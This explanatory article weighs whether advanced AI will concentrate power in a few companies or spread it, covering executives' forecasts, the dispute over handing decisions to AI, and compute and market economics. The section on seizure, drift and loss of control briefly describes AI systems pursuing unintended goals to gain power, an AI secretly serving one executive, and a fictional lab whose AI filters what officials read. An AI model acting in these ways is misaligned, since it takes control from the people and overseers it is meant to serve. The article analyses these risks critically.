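# Whether Advanced AI Will Concentrate Power in a Few Companies or Distribute It Widely

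## What concentrated and distributed power over AI mean

AI-driven concentration of power is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will leave a small group of people, in a few companies or in the governments that control those companies, making the decisions that matter for everyone else. The opposite is often called the "democratic path", a future in which many people use AI, share the income from it and have a say in the rules that govern it. People who expect different outcomes disagree about economics, how fast AI will improve, and whether the public can safely have the strongest models. They also disagree partly about what "democratic" means. A company may call it democratic to offer its chatbot to a billion people, while a critic points out that nobody outside the company chose what the chatbot will refuse to do, and both can be right about the facts.

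### Power and its concentration

The sociologist Max Weber thought of power as the likelihood that someone can get their way in dealings with others despite opposition. Stead and Hobbs apply this idea to AI in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, where they describe power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist.

A company's power is easiest to judge when customers, rivals, a court or a parliament object to what it wants. A company with a popular product often gets what it wants because its customers want the same thing, which is little evidence of power. Power is also an ability, so a supplier that could cut off a government's software has power over that government even if it never threatens to.

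Power can be concentrated to different degrees, and monopolies and dictatorships concentrated it before computers existed. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to gain power, that group severely disempowers most people, and the resulting order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Similarly, a concentrated outcome is a future in which a small group makes the important decisions and others cannot check it. A large market share alone is not enough, because a firm could sell 90% of the world's AI services and still have to obey courts and regulators and pay taxes.

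### Use, means, income and decisions

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four things AI companies meant when they talked about "democratising" their technology. Different speakers meant that more people should use AI, help develop it, share in its profits, or influence how societies govern it. Power over AI can be divided in the same four ways. Use of AI can be concentrated or distributed, and so can the means to build it (money, skilled staff, and compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run AI models), the income from it, and the decisions about it.

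Use of AI can be spread widely while income and decisions stay concentrated. For example, a chatbot could have a billion users while its owner alone writes its rules and keeps all the profit. Use on that scale is plausible. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, although Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that people with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once. Stead and Hobbs include a version of this case among their routes to extreme concentration, in which a developer makes its systems available to everyone but captures almost all of the economic benefit.

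Conversely, AI can benefit many people even when only a few can use it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Hardly anyone except pharmaceutical researchers needs such a tool, and a malicious user could use it to design toxins. A society might let only a few licensed laboratories use it and still make the resulting medicines available to anyone who is ill.

The rights to a company's income and control over the company can belong to different people. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed an unusual ownership structure when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on earnings. A trust whose members have no financial stake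 generally elects and removes a majority of the board. Another class of stock, held mostly by business partners, carries the usual economic rights and almost no votes. How much the trust limits the founders is debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as letting the founders largely run the company indefinitely, and as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. However much the trust limits the founders, an investor could buy a large share of Anthropic's future income and have very little say in what it builds.

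The means of building AI can spread without the other three. Over a year, more than a thousand volunteers around the world built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. The start-up Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French government provided money. Seger and colleagues cite the project as an example of wider participation in development. Such projects need someone to pay for the computers, and whoever pays has a good deal of influence over whether they happen.

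Spreading one of the four sometimes gets in the way of spreading another. If most people want tight restrictions on some kind of AI, respecting their decision means fewer people get to use or modify it. Seger and colleagues think the decision should take priority. In their view, wide access has no value apart from the interests and wishes of the people it affects, so they would reserve the word "democratic" for the way a society decides, and they suggest "broad accessibility" for the rest. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-model company Stability AI, objected to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such a powerful technology, and gave this as a reason for publishing his company's models for anyone to download. Stability AI made that choice alone, and as Seger and colleagues observe, Mostaque's argument for dispersing control left open who should make such a consequential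 choice.

Public participation in a company's decisions can give the public more or less power. A company may invite comments from anyone, but the participants are then self-selected and don't represent any particular group. It may instead put a question to a group drawn by lot to resemble the population, give the group access to experts, and bind itself to the answer. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes two company exercises, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, as initial steps, and proposes a scale of "democracy levels" for judging how far such efforts go. At least by the definition above, a consultation that the company is free to ignore does little to distribute power, because it gives the public no way to prevail when the company resists.

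The term "democratic path" therefore always needs a qualifier (democratic in use, in income or in decisions), because evidence for one of these is not evidence for the other two.

### How developers train, run and sell frontier models

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The model behind a chatbot is a program that uses a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn the text it receives into the text it produces. Training means finding good values for those numbers. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text and other data and has the model repeatedly predict which fragment comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more likely.

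Initial training produces a model that can continue almost any document but is a poor assistant. The developer therefore trains it further on examples of good answers, on judgements about which of two answers is better, and on tasks such as programming where a computer can check the result. Much of the power over decisions lies in this later training, because that is when the developer decides what the model will refuse, how it handles contested politics, and whose instructions take priority when a user and the company want different things.

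All of this takes large numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months. *Extreme power concentration*, written by Rose Hadshar for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate of $480 million for training Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that was the most expensive at the time. Running a finished model also costs money, because every answer requires new computation. Developers recover these costs in several ways. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that it had 900 million weekly users, including more than 50 million paying subscribers, that it was testing advertising, and that business customers brought in over 40% of its revenue. Many of those businesses reach the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's and receive answers.

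Neither subscribers nor API customers ever possess the model. Their requests go to computers that the developer owns or rents, and they receive only the answer. The developer can therefore keep records, block some kinds of request, change the model's behaviour overnight, raise the price or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and modify them, including by training the model to stop refusing what the developer taught it to refuse. No one can undo the release, because the developer does not control the copies. But access to the weights does not make everyone equal, because a large model needs expensive hardware to run at a useful speed, and people without that hardware still have to rent it.

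Several arrangements fall between these two, such as admitting only approved users or publishing a model with some components held back. These restrictions can fail because a developer's control over access depends on keeping the withheld files secret. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to academic researchers and others whom it approved case by case. Seger and colleagues recount that the weights leaked within about a week, and anyone could then download them.

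In late 2026, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the most capable models on general sale. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind.

### Power today

Any claim that AI will concentrate power needs a baseline. An 80,000 Hours profile gives one in round numbers. No country earns more than a quarter of world output, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies, where voters can remove their governments. The profile also describes deep inequality. More than 800 million people live on under $3 a day while three men have a combined fortune of about $1 trillion, and nearly six billion people live without free and fair elections. Still, 80,000 Hours argues that power today has many holders, and that AI could make its distribution much more lopsided.

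The numbers are still roughly right. International Monetary Fund projections in Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* put world output at $123.6 trillion and that of the United States at $31.8 trillion, or nearly 26%, so the "quarter" is now slightly too low. The company figure is based on revenue. 80,000 Hours used Walmart, at about 0.6% of world output, but Fortune reported in February 2026 that Amazon had overtaken it with $716.9 billion, which is also about 0.6%. Amazon's true share is smaller, because revenue includes the cost of goods that a retailer buys and resells, whereas a country's output counts only the value added.

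Companies that signed a proposal called the Windfall Clause would promise to give away a meaningful part of their profits in any year when those profits passed a threshold such as 1% of world output. At 2026 prices, that threshold would be $1.2 trillion, well over Amazon's total annual sales. No AI developer's profits are close to that, which gives a sense of how far today's economy is from a concentrated one.

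*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the share of the world's population living in democracies fell from 50% in 2005 to 26%, or 2.2 billion people, at the end of 2025. Of these, 0.6 billion live in liberal democracies, which have working courts, legislatures and civil liberties as well as fair elections. For the first time in over fifty years, the report no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, mainly because checks on the presidency have weakened, though it finds US elections largely unaffected so far. Other scholars may draw the lines differently, but the trend matters for AI because the three leading developers are all American. It also means that if political power is more concentrated in 2030 than in 2020, AI will not necessarily be the cause.

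World output and voting rights may also be the wrong places to look for early signs of concentrated power, since the means of building AI are already far more concentrated than the economy as a whole. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Most of the dispute is about whether such a lead turns into power over everything else.

### Seizure, drift and loss of control

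Power could change hands suddenly or slowly. In a sudden seizure, someone uses AI to take over an institution, for instance by commanding automated military forces in a coup. In a gradual shift, power moves without anyone breaking the law, and possibly without anyone intending the result. For example, as machines replace workers, governments might come to depend on a few AI companies for revenue and lose a practical reason to look after their citizens, even though elections continue. 80,000 Hours argues that the two can reinforce each other, because wealth makes a later seizure easier, and a seizure makes it easier to amass wealth and control what people know.

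A developer's advantage in AI and its power can grow at different speeds. Stead and Hobbs allow for a lead that grows gradually, one that opens rapidly when AI systems start improving AI, and one that appears instantly when somebody hacks or commandeers systems that others built. Even a rapid technical lead could take years to turn into political control. In a fictional scenario from the 80,000 Hours profile, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029 and wins three of nine seats on a government council. By 2035 its systems draft most of the council's proposals and filter what the other members read, and its executives could take over openly but don't need to.

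In all these cases, some people hold power over others. In a loss of control, AI systems control events instead, either because they pursue goals their makers did not intend and act to gain power, or because people hand over one task after another until humans decide very little. The executives of a company that lost control of its AI might have very little power, as defined above, even though they would own the most powerful technology in the world.

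80,000 Hours concedes that there is no sharp distinction between people using AI to concentrate power and humans losing control of AI, and that many scenarios would involve some of both. An AI system that secretly serves one executive would look, to everyone else, much like a system with a hidden purpose of its own, and the same audits might catch either. But the two risks sometimes require different remedies. A single developer with no competitors would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, which could make a loss of control less likely, but this arrangement would also concentrate human power the most.

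## The forecasts and who makes them

Much of what the public hears about who will hold power over AI comes from people who run AI companies. Their statements mix predictions, plans for their own firms, and views on what should happen. Only the predictions can turn out true or false, and there are fewer of them than the headlines suggest.

### OpenAI's two futures

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described two possible futures in *Our principles* (April 2026). In one, "a small handful of companies" controls superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. In the other, people hold power in a decentralised way. Altman thinks the second is much better, but doesn't say how likely either is. His only prediction in the passage is that one of the two will happen, which is doubtful. A single government could control AI, for instance, or a few companies could own the strongest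 models while courts and regulators limited the companies' power.

In its principles, OpenAI says it wants to put general-purpose AI in the hands of as many people as possible, and Altman writes that governments may need new economic models so that everyone shares the gains. He also writes that democratic processes, not just AI labs, should settle the key decisions, but he names no process that would bind OpenAI. He adds that OpenAI may at times have to restrict users' freedom in order to make society more resilient. Temporary tight restrictions would therefore be consistent with the principles, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is keeping to them.

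Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, returned to the subject in June in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They worry about power concentrated in governments and individuals as well as companies, and they argue that a future with widely distributed power is safer because concentrated power makes societies fragile. Their one dated forecast is that by March 2028, AI systems working alongside OpenAI's staff may do a significant fraction of its research.

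That forecast is in tension with the preference, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research might get far ahead of everyone else. Altman and Pachocki say they need such systems to make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. They also want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when safety work falls behind, but OpenAI is already building the automated researcher and no such organisation exists yet.

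Altman made his fullest argument for distributing power in a speech in India on February 19, 2026, transcribed in dig.watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He said that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He acknowledged that he could be wrong. The data-centre prediction would be hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure intellectual capacity.

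Altman then said that centralising AI "in one company or country could lead to ruin". He reasoned that if many people share control, some things will go wrong, but society avoids one enormous failure, a totalitarian government that nobody can remove. He called this a fundamental trade-off of democracy. The argument depends on the other failures staying small, but in the same speech he warned that freely available biology models could help people create new pathogens, and a pandemic would be a large failure. He said society must build defences against such misuse. One of the main disagreements about releasing powerful models quickly is whether society can build those defences in time.

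### From rival countries to rival companies

Altman previously framed the choice as one between democratic and authoritarian countries. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, describes an op-ed in which he asked whether the United States and its allies would lead in AI and spread its benefits, or whether authoritarian governments would use it to entrench their power. He wrote that there was "no third option", and called for tighter security at AI labs, far more data centres and power plants, export controls, and international norms led by a US coalition. "Democratic" AI in this sense means AI from democratic countries, largely regardless of who uses it, who profits from it or who makes decisions about it.

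In the 2024 version, the good side would win through American companies, but the April 2026 principles describe a handful of companies as the danger. If three American firms controlled all the best models and sold them cheaply around the world, that would look like success under the 2024 version and failure under the 2026 principles. If everyone instead used a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines, power over AI would be quite decentralised, but the United States would have lost its lead.

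Altman has used both framings. His India speech covered both companies and countries, and *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July he was still presenting the race as one between democracies and authoritarian states. The two framings favour different policies, since fear of a rival country is a reason to help the leading American labs grow faster, while fear of a handful of companies is a reason to limit them.

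### Three endgames

At a private meeting in October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely. The public account of the meeting comes from The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Long Yue's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a longer summary in Chinese, attributes the account to two people familiar with the matter.

Altman favours the first, an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would enforce safety standards on every developer of frontier models. He has wanted something like this since at least May 2023, when he and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an agency that could inspect systems, require audits and track compute use.

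He called the second the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. About a decade ago, Hassabis suggested that AI research could follow the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries share. The main labs would merge, or pool what they produce, and supply new models to the participating countries.

The third was the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, one developer builds AI that can improve itself, becomes rich enough to deprive its rivals of computing power, and "melts" their chips. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," Altman said, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). He said he included it for completeness. Long reports that some employees took it as a veiled criticism of Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to some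 of Anthropic's core members. Their interpretation is weak evidence about what Anthropic intends.

The inspectorate would leave the means of building AI with the companies and move some decisions to governments. The merger would put those means in one joint laboratory, and the effect on power would depend on who ran it and whether member countries could overrule it. Only the third plan would concentrate everything in one firm. Altman told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which plan to push for. He also said that the first two plans need large-scale coordination between companies or governments, and that for now OpenAI cannot yield any advantage to its competitors. If every leading lab reasons this way, they will keep racing even though each would prefer an agreement.

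### Amodei's list of who might seize power

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries more about governments. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he ranked the actors that might use AI to seize or entrench power. He considered their access to AI, their existing political power, and whether they have a history of repression.

The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI industries come second. Amodei wants them to have AI for defence, but AI tools need few people to operate them, so a government could get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and intelligence services on its own citizens. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres come third, because they could confiscate the centres. AI companies come fourth. They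 have the expertise, the data centres and daily contact with huge numbers of users, whom they could in principle manipulate, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Amodei puts companies like his own last on his list of actors that might use AI to build an autocracy, and calls it "somewhat awkward" to include them. They come last because much of what a company would have to do is illegal or would look very suspicious, while a government can change the law. A critic might still object to the order, since Amodei runs one of these companies.

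The mechanism is roughly the same in each case. Autocrats today need soldiers, police officers and censors, who sometimes refuse orders. Autonomous drones, AI surveillance and personalised propaganda would make autocrats much less dependent on them. Amodei considers the objection that defences will improve too, with drones countering drones and better security countering hacking. He replies that only someone with comparably powerful AI could build such defences, so they would depend on a balance of power between AI systems. That balance might not last, because each generation of AI can help design the next and the leader's advantage may keep growing.

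He adds that even a stable balance might not protect ordinary people. Several governments with powerful AI could be too evenly matched to conquer one another, while each concentrates power at home and represses its own population.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's second essay of the year, published in June, focuses more on companies than his first. He notes that companies such as the East India Company have sometimes captured the state or come to act like one, and he now worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. He would require independent testing of the largest models, let the government block the release of dangerous ones, and give anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. He also warns of very fast economic growth combined with very high inequality, and suggests taxing AI companies or capital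 gains to support people who lose their jobs.

Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, which would concentrate the means of building AI in one group of countries rather than distribute it as widely as possible. The plan relies on those countries remaining democracies, and Amodei writes that safeguards are eroding in some democracies.

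Amodei is also uneasy about how power in the AI industry became concentrated almost overnight and by accident, Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*. In August, according to Fortune (2026), he rejected the idea that society must choose between regulation that concentrates power and open models that distribute it widely.

### Which outcome is the default

The executives mostly describe dangers and don't say what will happen if nobody intervenes. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, worries in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) that concentration of power, in a few organisations or in AI itself, could be the "default path". He speaks only for himself in the essay.

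In the 1970s, hobbyists hoped that small, cheap machines would free people from the mainframes of large corporations, and the personal computer did put computing in private homes. He argues that AI is moving in the opposite direction, because the reliable way to make models more intelligent is to use more compute, data and power, which is expensive. If only a few organisations can afford this, they may capture all the economic value. People may also find it hard to resist giving AI systems more control in exchange for economic or military advantages.

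Barak doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, because legislators and institutions can decide how much efficiency or safety to give up for personal freedom. He accepts that the risks are real, but notes that American governments have cited real threats before, including Soviet spies in the 1950s, to justify restrictions that people later regretted. He also doubts that society could concentrate AI temporarily for safety and distribute it afterwards, since revolutions that centralise power often end in authoritarian rule. The objection applies to Amodei's coalition as well as to any lab that hopes to win the race and then share.

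One could reasonably expect the opposite, that power will stay distributed unless something unusual happens. Many actors still hold economic power, several developers compete at the frontier, and open-weight models follow close behind. A developer that charges too much can lose its customers to a rival, and governments still have armies, courts and the power to tax. Power would concentrate only if something broke this pattern, such as a capability lead that keeps growing because AI is doing the research, or a government takeover of the labs.

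The two sides could agree on all of today's facts and still disagree about the future. They could disagree about whether AI systems that do AI research will widen the leader's advantage faster than rivals can copy its advances, and about whether the cost of a frontier model will rise faster than the number of organisations able to pay for one. Barak's argument depends only on the rise in cost, so power could concentrate even without a sudden leap in capability.

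In these statements, neither OpenAI's leaders nor Barak gives a probability of a concentrated outcome. Without one, a forecast that concentration "could" happen cannot be proved wrong. The research organisation Forethought has estimated some of the relevant probabilities, which appear in the discussion of whether a company could escape its government.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

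In November 2026 the companies' leaders argued in public about handing power to the AI systems themselves. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems if it can do so safely. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

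Executives at other companies had been criticizing the idea without mentioning Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that many people in AI safety expect a handover, and that some of them think it would be good and others don't. Ball's remark separates the claim that humanity will hand over authority from the claim that it should, a distinction missing from much of the argument.

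Mills also quoted Amodei's earlier remarks. In a February interview, Amodei said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans, perhaps based on human values. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

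Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that he does not believe humans should surrender their free will to AI, and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". In his view, the report confused letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin,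 2026). Axios stood by its story. Amodei cited earlier writing in which he had supported democratic oversight, but *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic.

The public quotations show that Amodei wants AI to make some important decisions, which is a narrower claim than the headline about free will. His distinction between tasks and government explains most of the quotations, but it works less well for cases in between. An AI that allocates a hospital's budget is completing a task and also deciding who gets treatment, and an AI that distributes a whole economy's resources is governing by any ordinary definition.

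Altman's position has the same difficulty. He called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference in November, but he had earlier said in India that society would probably need superintelligence to help design new forms of governance. In March he predicted that presidents and chief executives would eventually have to rely heavily on AI to do their jobs (Fortune, 2026). A president who signs whatever the AI recommends is formally in charge, but real influence would lie with the AI, or with the company that trained it and decided what kind of advice it gives. Castro thinks the executives may be less divided than their rhetoric suggests, and that seems right about what their companies are building.

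### Commercial motives

OpenAI sells AI to the general public, so it benefits if governments equate wide use with democracy. Critics made a version of this charge when OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper on April 6, 2026. The paper suggested public wealth funds, shorter working weeks and other responses to superintelligence. Goldman (2026) collected reactions in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote that the proposals were too large to come about without serious political work, and read the paper as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". The critics were responding to the policy paper, as OpenAI did not publish its principles until three weeks later, but both documents promise to share prosperity widely.

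Other critics were less dismissive. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the paper's suggestions on audits and incident reports were good. But he complained that Leading the Future, a campaign group whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was attacking politicians for policies OpenAI now endorsed. The group had campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Company leaders' spending is better evidence of their preferences than a list of ideas, though Brockman's donations don't necessarily reflect OpenAI's policy.

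Anthropic faces the reverse accusation. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* contends that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors, since strict rules may burden small developers more than large ones. The export controls he supports would also slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they sharpened their warnings about self-improving AI in June, and some critics saw the warnings as an attempt to impress investors, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026).

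Motives like these are a reason to check a forecast, but they don't make it false, since a company can profit from a correct warning. Each company's preferred policy also suits its own business, so charges of self-interest give little reason to trust one company's forecast over another's.

### Claims that could be checked

An indicator is useful for testing the forecasts only if they imply different values for it. The number of people who use AI is a poor indicator, because people who expect concentration also expect billions of users. The gap between the models that developers use internally and the models they sell to the public is more informative. The table gives one such indicator for each of the four things that can be concentrated, with thresholds that are judgement calls. The end of 2028 is a good time to check them, because the deadlines for Altman's forecast about data centres and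 OpenAI's forecast about its own research will both have passed.

| What could be concentrated | Indicator | Counts for a concentrated outcome | Counts for continued distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Time between a developer's first internal use of its best model and general sale of an equally good one | More than a year, and growing | A few months, with no upward trend |
| Means | The five largest owners' share of AI compute, and how far open-weight models lag behind (now some months) | Share above 80% and a lag of more than two years | Share below half, or a lag that stays under a year |
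| Income | The largest AI developer's yearly profit after tax, as a share of world output | Above 1% | Far below 1%, with competition pushing prices down towards costs |
| Decisions | What happens when a court, regulator or legislature orders a leading developer to do something it opposes | The developer ignores the order or gets the law changed, and officials stop trying | The developer complies, and courts can also overrule the government |

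Large owners of compute such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of what they own, so their share of compute shows who could cut off access, but not necessarily who trains the best models. Profit is also an imperfect measure, because a company can reinvest its income for years and report little of it as profit.

The decisions row distinguishes Amodei's main fear from the one in OpenAI's principles. If companies obey every order but a government uses their models for mass surveillance and its courts cannot stop it, Amodei was right to rank states as a greater danger than companies. If governments repeatedly try and fail to restrain the leading developers, the danger was the handful of companies that Altman described.

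OpenAI's strategy assumes that giving people access to AI also gives them power. Mixed results could show that this assumption is wrong, even if OpenAI keeps its promise about access. This would happen if, by the end of 2028, the public can buy models nearly as good as those developers use internally, but one or two developers take most of the profit and no regulator can make them change course.

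## Why frontier AI sits with a few companies, and how it spreads

Barak expects concentration because frontier models may become too expensive for all but a few organisations. High costs do favour a small number of developers, but developers also learn from one another, some give their models away, and the price of any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Researchers have measured most of these factors, some much better than others.

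### Expensive to build, cheap to copy

Training a model is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once no matter how many customers it has. After training, the developer can copy the weights to another machine for almost nothing, so training costs far less per customer for a company with a hundred million customers than for a company with one million.

The final training run, which produces the model on sale, is only part of the fixed cost. Developers first run smaller experiments, generate training data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that final runs took roughly a tenth of it. The shares were fairly similar at two much smaller Chinese companies,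 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax.

Final training runs have become more expensive too. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023, adjusted for inflation. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions.

Running copies of an AI model is expensive, even though making them is cheap. Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for answering customers' requests, with revenue of $4.5 billion. The compute for serving customers therefore cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. This cost grows with the number of customers, which limits the advantage of size.

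### How many firms a market can support

In a textbook model of competition, a fixed cost limits the number of firms. Suppose demand follows P = a − bQ, where P is the price and Q is the total quantity sold by all firms. Nobody buys at a price of a or above, and the price falls by b for each extra unit sold. Each firm must pay a fixed cost F before it can sell anything, and each unit costs c to supply. The firms are identical, and each chooses how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given.

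A firm that sells one more unit gains P − c on it, but the price drops by b on all the q units it sells, which costs it bq. It stops expanding when the gain equals the loss, so P − c = bq. With n firms, Q = nq, and substituting this into the demand equation gives q = (a − c)/(b(n + 1)). Each firm then earns (P − c)q = (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²) before paying F. New firms enter as long as these earnings exceed F, and entry stops when

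n + 1 = (a − c)/√(bF).

If n isn't a whole number, it is rounded down. For example, if a is $100, c is $40, b is $1 and F is $100, then n + 1 = 60/10 = 6, so the market supports five firms. Each sells 10 units at $50, and the $10 margin per unit just covers the fixed cost. If F quadruples to $400, then n + 1 = 60/20 = 3, and only two firms survive. The price rises to $60, and total sales fall from 50 units to 40.

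If the number of customers also quadruples, people buy four times as much at any given price, so b falls to a quarter of what it was, bF returns to its old value, and the market supports five firms again. In this model, a rising training cost drives out competitors only if it rises faster than the market grows.

So far the market has grown faster than the cost of developing frontier models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $2.1 billion a year at the start of 2024 and $105 billion by August 2026. Their revenue grew fiftyfold, while the cost of the largest training run grew roughly tenfold. Counting all research compute narrows the gap, but revenue probably still grew faster. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and if half of that goes to research, as in 2025, it will spend five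 times as much on research compute as it did in 2024. On these figures the model predicts room for more frontier developers than there were in 2024, yet two companies take most of the revenue.

One reason is that F isn't really fixed. A developer that spends more on research gets a better model, and customers will pay extra for the best one. A larger market justifies spending more to win it, so growth can raise the cost of competing instead of making room for more competitors. Economists call this kind of spending an endogenous sunk cost.

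Another assumption is that firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. If two firms instead set prices, sold identical products and could each serve everyone, they would undercut each other until the price fell to c. Neither would recover its fixed cost, and only one could survive. Choosing quantities is more realistic when firms must commit to capacity in advance, as AI developers do. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About half of that falls due by the end of 2030. Anthropic must pay regardless of demand, so these commitments also work like a fixed cost.

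Finally, firms in the model have to cover their costs from sales. But Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising profits, and investors can keep a start-up going for years. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. This kind of funding can keep more firms competing than the formula allows, though it mostly goes to firms that are already close to the lead.

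In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several, while competition behind the frontier should be intense. That distinction fits 2026 well. In a follow-up, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), they described fierce competition among the leading developers, but warned that economies of scale could still allow one of them to dominate. They also warned about vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, such as the data centres, the model and the products built on it.

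### Scarce chips and memory

A newcomer with enough money would still have to find chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, based on financial filings, analysts' reports and the developers' disclosures of electrical power. The unit is the equivalent of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The last column divides each estimate by 16 million, Epoch AI's central guess at how many H100 equivalents were running worldwide.

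| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Approximate share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together the five used about 38% of the total, or about half if chips took longer to install and only 12 million were running. The rest did other work, such as running smaller developers' models and the systems that select posts and advertisements on social media.

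Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta owned about 10%, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft together owned at most about 61%, somewhat less than the two-thirds that Stead and Hobbs report.

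The two leading developers' share of the world's AI compute could rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a simple illustration, not a forecast, in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple the compute they use each year, while the world total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. To keep up that pace afterwards, they would need the whole chip industry to grow as fast as they do, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

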